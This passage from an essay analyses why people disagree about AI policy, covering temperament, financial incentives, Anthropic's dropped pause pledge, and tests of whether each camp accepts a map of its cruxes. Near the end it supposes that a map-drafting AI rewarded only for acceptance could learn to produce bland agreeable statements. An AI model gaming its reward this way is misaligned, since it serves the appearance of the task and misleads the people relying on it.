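That is better evidence for the influence of values than for temperament, since liberty is a moral commitment. AE Studio doesn't say whether people who valued liberty were more or less likely to support a pause, and the best of many predictors can still be a weak one. The model also didn't control for beliefs about AI. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, acknowledged that the question doesn't distinguish support for a full pause from support for a dramatic slowdown. It was meant to find out whether researchers found the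 current pace acceptable.

AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so anyone could extend the analysis. The answers include whether each researcher expected AGI within five years and whether they thought alignment research was on track. An analyst could compare researchers who gave the same answers to both questions and valued liberty equally, then check whether neuroticism or openness still predicted support for a pause.

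Even a positive result could be misleading. Suppose neuroticism has a correlation of 0.3 with a person's true estimate of the risk, the estimate has a correlation of 0.5 with support for a pause, and neuroticism affects support only through the estimate. Neuroticism and support will then have a correlation of 0.15. If half the variation in people's reported estimates is noise, about half of that correlation will remain after the analyst controls for the reported estimates, and neuroticism will wrongly seem to affect support directly. Asking about the risk in several ways would reduce the noise.

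None of these studies set out to run the test on people who publish plans. Some of these people may have answered AE Studio's survey, since 18% of its alignment researchers helped to lead an organisation, but the answers are anonymous. There may also be too few such people. Researchers would need about 490 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a link as weak as the one in New Zealand. With 85, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.3 or more.

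### Whether temperament counts against a view

Explaining someone's opinion by their temperament doesn't show that the opinion is false. An engineer may inspect a bridge because she is anxious and find a real crack. Her colleague's calm temperament may be why he didn't look.

Temperament can affect how much we learn from someone's word. Suppose 10% of bridges are cracked, and an anxious engineer reports a crack in 90% of those and in 60% of the sound ones. Her report raises the chance of a crack to only about 14%. If her colleague reports cracks in 60% of cracked bridges and 5% of sound ones, his report raises the chance to about 57%. But if she photographs the crack, we can judge the photograph without knowing anything about her. Similarly, a forecaster's temperament may be a reason to discount a probability given without an argument, but it isn't a reason to ignore an argument that other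 people can check.

People can also argue about how much weight to give theory. Both groups in the forecasting study accepted that their own way of reasoning can fail. The concerned participants knew that many people had wrongly predicted huge changes from new technology, and the sceptics knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly. The groups could agree on a list of past warnings that relied mainly on theory and count how many came true. If one in 20 did, a weight of 5% would be easier to defend than 50% or 0.05%.

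They would probably disagree about what belongs on the list. Blake's example of a warning that had little to do with reality was the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Someone else might say the warning was right and programmers prevented the failures by fixing their code. But that disagreement is about what happened, so they can investigate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. The answers due in 2030 may show which group's way of reasoning worked better over several years. The institute leaves open how much we should trust the same people's forecasts for 2100 if they do well by 2030.

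## Institutional position and incentives

A person's job, like their temperament, can influence their plan for AI. It could do so in four ways, three of which don't require anyone to be greedy. The other is money. When the head of an AI company argues against a moratorium, critics often say that he is protecting his shares.

### Money, selection, audience and options

Someone with shares in an AI company, or a career that depends on one, has an incentive to believe that building AI is acceptable. By November 2026, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees held a total of about $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* That averages about $44 million per employee. If the total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

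People also tend to join organisations they already agree with. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because it was known for some responsible practice. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence probably wouldn't apply. A company's staff may therefore share opinions even if working there changed nobody's mind.

A plan also has to suit its audience. An executive who wants a senator's support might leave out a forecast that the senator would find absurd. Other audiences make people more candid. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", perhaps because companies that hide risks from shareholders can face lawsuits.

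Finally, people in different jobs have different options. A company can slow itself down but can't order a treaty. Suppose a minister and a chief executive both think there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, and both use the scores from the earlier table. Only the minister can arrange a worldwide pause. If the chief executive's company stops alone, its rivals carry on. The result is just as bad if alignment is hard, and slightly worse than before if it is easy, because a careful company has lost its influence:

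| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Worldwide pause | 80 | 40 | 64 |
| One company pauses alone | 95 | 0 | 57 |

The minister should arrange the pause. The chief executive can choose only between 60 and 57, so she should keep building and ask the minister for a pause. The two act differently although they share the same beliefs and values, and neither is biased. Scott Alexander, who doesn't run an AI company, also advises laboratories against stopping alone.

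### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2023, Anthropic pledged in the policy that it would pause if its models became dangerous before it had the required safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that would stop even well-resourced attackers from misusing a stolen model, while its own plans promise ambitious research into better security. Anthropic says it would still delay a highly capable model that it couldn't show to be safe if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level had strong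 safeguards.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't achieve some of the safeguards alone. The policy adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it will make future cooperation harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka believes these assurances made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic, and that the senior employees who gave them became very rich. Williams and Freund,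 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause for when rivals had weaker safeguards, but agree that Anthropic let people think the pledge was binding.

Anthropic and its critics could both be right. Habryka himself called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that anyone who breaks a promise should be held accountable.

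Anthropic's limited options justify the change only if a lone pause would achieve little. In the example above, if a lone pause has a probability *q* of persuading the rest of the world to join, it is worth

57(1 − q) + 64q = 57 + 7q,

which is more than 60 only if *q* is above about 43%. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks a lone slowdown would probably look like crying wolf, because nobody can yet make a widely convincing case that the risk is high. He led the rewrite of the policy. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have spurred others to act. This is a disagreement about how the world works, so it belongs on a crux map whatever anyone's motives are.

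Karnofsky also provides some of the best evidence that commercial incentives put pressure on factual judgements. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at great cost. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

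Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence. Williams and Freund list easy commitments that it could have made alone in February, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released very capable models, so a lack of options can't explain why it left them out. In November, however, Amodei asked for regulators with the power to block both releases and internal training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that cared only about revenue would have less reason to ask for that, although asking risks little if Congress is unlikely to agree.

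Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei proposed making every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. Anthropic's limited options could explain the shorter wait, because a long one would put it behind only if its rivals didn't have to wait too. But a company protecting its profits might make the same offer.

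Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently don't always punish a delay. Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable, though the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

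### Employees who asked for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow AI down, had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). If employees only defended the value of their shares, we would expect fewer of them to sign.

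Financial self-interest could still explain the letter in a subtler way. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so signing probably didn't put many careers at risk. The letter also asked for the ability to slow down later, which required no sacrifice at the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would rather slow down together than race together. In that position, even a selfish employee might sign the letter and continue working as before.

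Most Anthropic employees didn't sign the letter. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked there, they would have been a quarter of its staff in November. The others may have disagreed, feared for their shares or never seen the letter.

Another letter from 2026 is harder to explain by financial interest. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused to do on the military's terms, so the signatories were asking their employers to risk losing business. They seem to have been defending a value, and their position can be explained without any forecast about superintelligence.

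### People who resigned or changed employer

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026 after four months. In his resignation post, he said both companies were gambling with people's lives. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still held shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

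We know that Coxon became more outspoken, but not whether his beliefs changed. He didn't point to a particular discovery at Anthropic, and told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he worried pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. He recommended coordination between companies and possibly a temporary halt to improving models. In November he spoke at a protest that called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, so his advice may have become stricter after he left.

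In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable, but express their fears in private. If so, a crux map drawn from their interviews would understate how worried they are. He also said that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but kept building because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. On his account, Anthropic's staff share his fear but disagree with him about whether companies can coordinate.

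*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at the company, so two people can evidently agree that the danger is serious and disagree about whether to help build AI. His reply also shows that an employee can say such things in public. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

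Hubinger changed his advice while working for the same employer. He had defended the old policy by pointing to its clear conditions for a pause. After version 3.0 came out, he wrote in LessWrong's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should put less faith in such policies, because they depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. His stated reason was a changed belief about politics, though his employer had just changed its position too.

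Karnofsky moved in the opposite direction from Coxon. In 2023, he worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. METR's original proposal already let companies continue if their rivals refused to slow down, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. Habryka criticized other employees but agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent with him. Another reader disagreed and quoted an earlier report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI if necessary.

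If Karnofsky held his view before he took his job, the job can't have caused it. But he was already married to one of Anthropic's founders in 2023, so his earlier writing doesn't show what he would have thought without a financial interest in the company.

### When a motive matters

A person's motive or temperament doesn't refute their argument, and rejecting an argument because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for a separate research organisation, disliked the new policy at first but accept much of Anthropic's case against a unilateral pause.

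As with the anxious engineer, though, a motive can affect how much we learn from what someone says. Suppose 30% of new models cross a danger threshold. A company with nothing to lose admits it in 90% of those cases, while a company that would have to pause admits it in only 50%. Neither ever reports a crossing that didn't happen, so we can believe either company when it admits to one. When the first company says its model is below the threshold, there is about a 4% chance that the model has crossed it. When the second company says so, the chance is about 18%.

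An incentive to reassure people makes reassurance less informative without making admissions less credible. Hubinger had little to gain financially by saying that Anthropic had no plan, and Karnofsky had little to gain by describing the pressure he felt, which is a reason to take both statements seriously.

In LessWrong's discussion, one commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the new policy without mentioning that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, were about to become billionaires. The commenter blamed the forum's habit of discussing arguments instead of the people who make them. That habit works well for the claim that a lone pause would fail, but less well for Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

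Critics have incentives too. A campaign group may depend on donors who fear AI, and its staff probably joined because they already feared AI. Coxon gave up shares, but his post drew more than 125 million views, and some people value attention more than money. We should judge his argument about racing on its merits, but be more careful with his account of what executives say in private.

### Separating selection from influence

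As the surveys of researchers showed, people in different sectors have different views of AI. To find out whether their jobs caused the difference, researchers could question people who had just received an offer from an AI company, before they decided whether to accept, and ask again two years later. The results for the chance of an AI catastrophe might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | At the time of the offer | Two years later |
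|---|---|---|
| Accepted the job | 15% | 9% |
| Turned it down | 25% | 23% |

The 10-point gap at the start can't be due to working at the company. Estimates then fell by four points more among those who accepted the job than among the others, which could be due to the job's influence. A comparison with people who wanted the job but narrowly missed getting it would be even better, because both groups would have made the same choice.

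The researchers would also have to track people who left. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 10%, for an average of 18%. If ten of the worried employees resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of only current staff would make it look as though the company had influenced its employees' views.

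Vesting dates could help isolate the effect of money. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest. If people became more critical in public soon after that date but their answers in anonymous surveys did not change, money would be affecting their candour and not their beliefs. A survey could also test Coxon's claim about executives by showing whether they give higher estimates of the risk anonymously than in interviews.

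Public consultations could help to isolate the effect of people's options. A government asks companies, non-profits and individuals what it should do, so they are all advising the same audience, with the same powers. If a company and a non-profit asked the government for the same rules, but the company promised much less in its own safety policy, its limited options could explain the difference. If the company also asked for weaker rules than the non-profit did, we would have to look for a difference in beliefs, values or incentives.

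## Asking each camp whether it accepts the map

An outsider who explains a plan by its author's shareholdings, temperament or beliefs about alignment may be wrong, and the author is often well placed to notice. In the endorsement test, the mapmaker shows each camp the account of its own position, asks whether the view and the reasons are stated correctly, and records what people accept, correct and reject. The podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* were not given the chance to check how it described their views.

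### Restating and impersonating an opponent

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended that debaters restate an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before criticising it. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in which the opponent should reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

A 1972 experiment came close to an endorsement test. As Econlib describes it, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War to write some statements that a typical hawk would endorse and some that a typical dove would. Other hawks then judged the hawk statements, and other doves judged the dove statements. Both groups rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side.

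The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test in *The Ideological Turing Test*, published on Bet On It. Caplan, a libertarian, would pose as a liberal in a chat room with five actual liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. He warned that a fair test has to compare similar people, such as intellectuals with intellectuals. In the AI debate, that would mean comparing one camp's researchers with the other's researchers, not its campaigners.

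The judges shouldn't know who wrote what. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian describes posing as a liberal for readers who knew his real views. More of them thought he had failed than succeeded. He blamed this on their knowing his views, but also on his having politely left out the harsh things many liberals say about libertarians.

Impostors did much better in a blind test. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and half were pretending. Another 746 partisans tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. A statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that people missed. One reader objected that these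 judges couldn't question the writers, as judges could in Caplan's chat room.

*The straw man effect* (2022), by Mike Yeomans, asked partisans to describe the common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and found that they imitated their opponents poorly, according to Experimental History. The topic may explain the difference. Americans constantly hear what each party wants, but few people hear much about the reasons behind rival AI plans, so success at imitating a Republican is weak evidence that a mapmaker understands Narayanan and Kapoor.

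Brand and colleagues show why a test also needs a baseline. They asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit, and 1,200 others rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An argument passed the absolute test if a rater who held the position it defended agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if that rater scored it at least as high as their side's average rating for its own members' arguments. When vegans argued the non-vegan side, only 32% of the ratings passed the absolute test, but 71% passed the relative one. Non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.49 out of 7 on average.

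### A protocol with scores

A test of a crux map for AI could have five steps:

1. **Divide the account into short statements.** Beliefs should be separate from links. "People can control advanced AI without aligning it" is a belief, and "If that control failed, I would support limits on who can obtain powerful AI" is a link.
2. **Collect statements for comparison.** Members of each camp write their own reasons at the same length. The mapmaker adds a few vague statements that almost anyone could accept.
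3. **Hide the authors.** Readers from both camps see all the statements in random order, and accept, correct or reject each one as a description of their own view.
4. **Revise the map** and test the new version on different readers.
5. **Ask the plans' authors openly.** They would recognise their own arguments, so they can't take a blind test, but their corrections may be the most useful.

Two scores would summarise the answers. Fidelity is the share of a camp that accepts the map's statement, divided by the share that accepts a typical statement by one of its own members. Distinctiveness is the share of the camp that accepts the statement minus the share of the rival camp that does. Here are some invented results for a camp whose members accept 80% of each other's statements:

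| Statement on the map | Own camp accepts | Rival camp accepts | Fidelity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs sensible safeguards | 96% | 94% | 1.2 | 2 points |
| People can control AI without aligning it | 72% | 8% | 0.9 | 64 points |
| Self-improving AI would change my advice | 24% | 70% | 0.3 | −46 points |

The statement about safeguards has the highest fidelity but is useless because it describes both camps equally well. The negative score for self-improving AI suggests that the mapmaker has attributed one camp's crux to the other. The mapmaker should also report each camp's scores separately, since an average of 0.65 could hide scores of 0.95 and 0.35.

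### A crux that one side did not recognise

Something like that negative score occurred in 2025, when Scott Alexander replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued against six claims that he attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- AI progress has strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
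- Control without alignment is enough to limit the risk.
- Speculative risks deserve less priority.
- Distant risks don't call for preparation now.

Alexander called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design, the "key point of disagreement", though he noticed that it was a minor point in the essay he was answering. He expected this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about its limits would no longer matter.

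Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander's cruxes were quite different from theirs. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think a better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, so they had seen little reason to discuss it. Alexander could have anticipated this, because his reply quotes their statement that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

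They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself this way. But self-improvement needn't be a crux, because it might not change their advice.

The two sides also disagreed about what a forecast should contain. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and treated the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview, because they think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. They gave no date, so Alexander offered what he called a guess of 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. In an endorsement test, he would have asked them whether they accepted that estimate.

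They also talked past each other about human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to think evolution had made people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they weren't making a claim about biology. They read his reply several times and still couldn't work out exactly where they disagreed with him.

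The AI Futures Project rejected part of its opponents' map too. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while open-source AI would do the reverse. Alexander called this a strawman because his team doesn't recommend banning open-source AI while leaving companies alone. He said real proposals mostly restrict companies or take the form of treaties.

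### What a corrected map would contain

| Question | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can better AI overcome obstacles outside AI systems? | Yes. AI companies adopt it quickly, and superintelligence could help cut red tape | No. Institutions and laws change slowly however capable AI is | Possible double crux about speed |
| Can people control advanced AI without aligning it? | Only while it is close to human level | Yes, without scientific breakthroughs | Possible double crux about safety |
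| Will self-improvement lead to superintelligence? | Yes | No | Crux for the AI Futures Project, warning sign for Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Should policymakers rely on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe? | Yes, with other tools | No | Dispute about method |

The map labels the double cruxes "possible" because neither side has said which policies it would switch to if it changed its mind. The map also needs different arrows for each camp. The AI Futures Project thinks control will eventually fail because of self-improvement, so its map needs an arrow from one to the other. Alexander agrees that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as his opponents expect. Narayanan and Kapoor would not need that arrow, because they think the important limits on AI's power would remain even if AI improved itself.

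Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the two maps predict different reactions to this news. On Alexander's map, it should push Narayanan and Kapoor towards his side. On the corrected map, they would first want to know whether the outside obstacles were weakening and whether people could still control the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields, and said that such abilities would challenge their theses much more strongly.

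They declined to answer Alexander point by point and offered moderated conversations instead. They had taken part in eight to ten of these over the previous year. In a live conversation, each side can correct a misreading before the other builds an argument on it.

### Good summaries without convergence

A call from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study shows how a participant's correction can improve a map. Blake, a sceptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, couldn't work out why they disagreed. Their moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities he hadn't thought of, while Wesley was looking at a few specific dangers. Blake said that might be fair. Wesley said it was close, but denied that he looked only at specific dangers and asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all the futures that nobody had predicted. The moderator then proposed that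 they disagreed about whether to expect safety or disaster by default.

Most of the study's evidence that the groups understood each other came from a final survey, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for each side's three best arguments. The researchers compared the answers and judged that they mostly matched, but did not directly ask participants whether the other group understood them.

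The lists the researchers compiled differ in places. Two of the sceptics' own arguments have no heading in the concerned group's summary of the sceptical case: that AI may not want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Both concern questions the researchers identified as main drivers of the disagreement. The concerned participants may have known these arguments and thought others were better, since they could name only three. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to cite the need for caution about unlikely disasters as one of the best arguments for concern. A reader who relied on the sceptics' summary might think the concerned group was worried about a remote possibility, when its median forecast was 20%.

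Even so, the groups understood each other fairly well and still finished about 20 points apart. By contrast, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagreed about what their cruxes were, yet their teams published a joint text in November 2025 with policies they all supported. Endorsement of a map therefore shouldn't count as progress towards agreement, and lasting disagreement doesn't show that the map is unfair.

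### What people may get wrong about themselves

People often can't tell what caused their choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the one furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and denied that position had mattered. In later work on "choice blindness", Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to fill in a questionnaire about moral principles, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Many people didn't notice, and some went on to defend the opposite of what they had said.

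Someone who has written about AI for years would probably notice if a map reversed their conclusion, but may still be wrong about what led them to it. Blake told Wesley that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. He admitted that this might seem inconsistent with his very low forecast, and compared the search for something that would change his mind to "pinning jello to the wall". If he had endorsed a crux at that point, his endorsement would have been weak evidence that the crux was real.

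People can also accept a reason without acting on it. The non-vegans in Brand and colleagues' study agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism than with arguments against it (4.55 compared with 4.49).

People may disown a crux because it is unflattering. Suppose half of the executives who oppose a moratorium would support one if they owned no shares. If 5% of that half admit it, and 1% of the other executives wrongly say the same, an executive's denial lowers the chance that shares are the crux from 50% to only 49%, while an admission raises it to 83%. A mapmaker should therefore record a denial of an unflattering crux but not treat it as a refutation.

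People can also accept a distorted account of their own view. In *Fooling the Victim*, Stevens (2021) argues that this can happen to people who have never fully worked out their reasons or have forgotten some of them. She thinks that it is especially likely in adversarial arguments, and that cooperation doesn't reliably prevent it.

Language models could make this problem worse, because they can produce agreeable statements quickly. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement of common ground from the opinions of a small group. Participants preferred its statements to those by human mediators more often than not. A similar system could draft a crux map and revise it after each correction. But if its developers rewarded it only for acceptance, it might learn to write statements such as "AI needs sensible safeguards". They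 should also reward it for statements that distinguish one camp from another.

A camp's endorsement of a map can show that the map represents its members fairly, but not that the beliefs on it cause their advice. To test whether one of those beliefs does, Narayanan and Kapoor could say in advance what they would recommend if control without alignment failed in specified trials. If it failed and their advice stayed the same, their belief that control can work without alignment would not have been a crux, even if they had endorsed the whole map.
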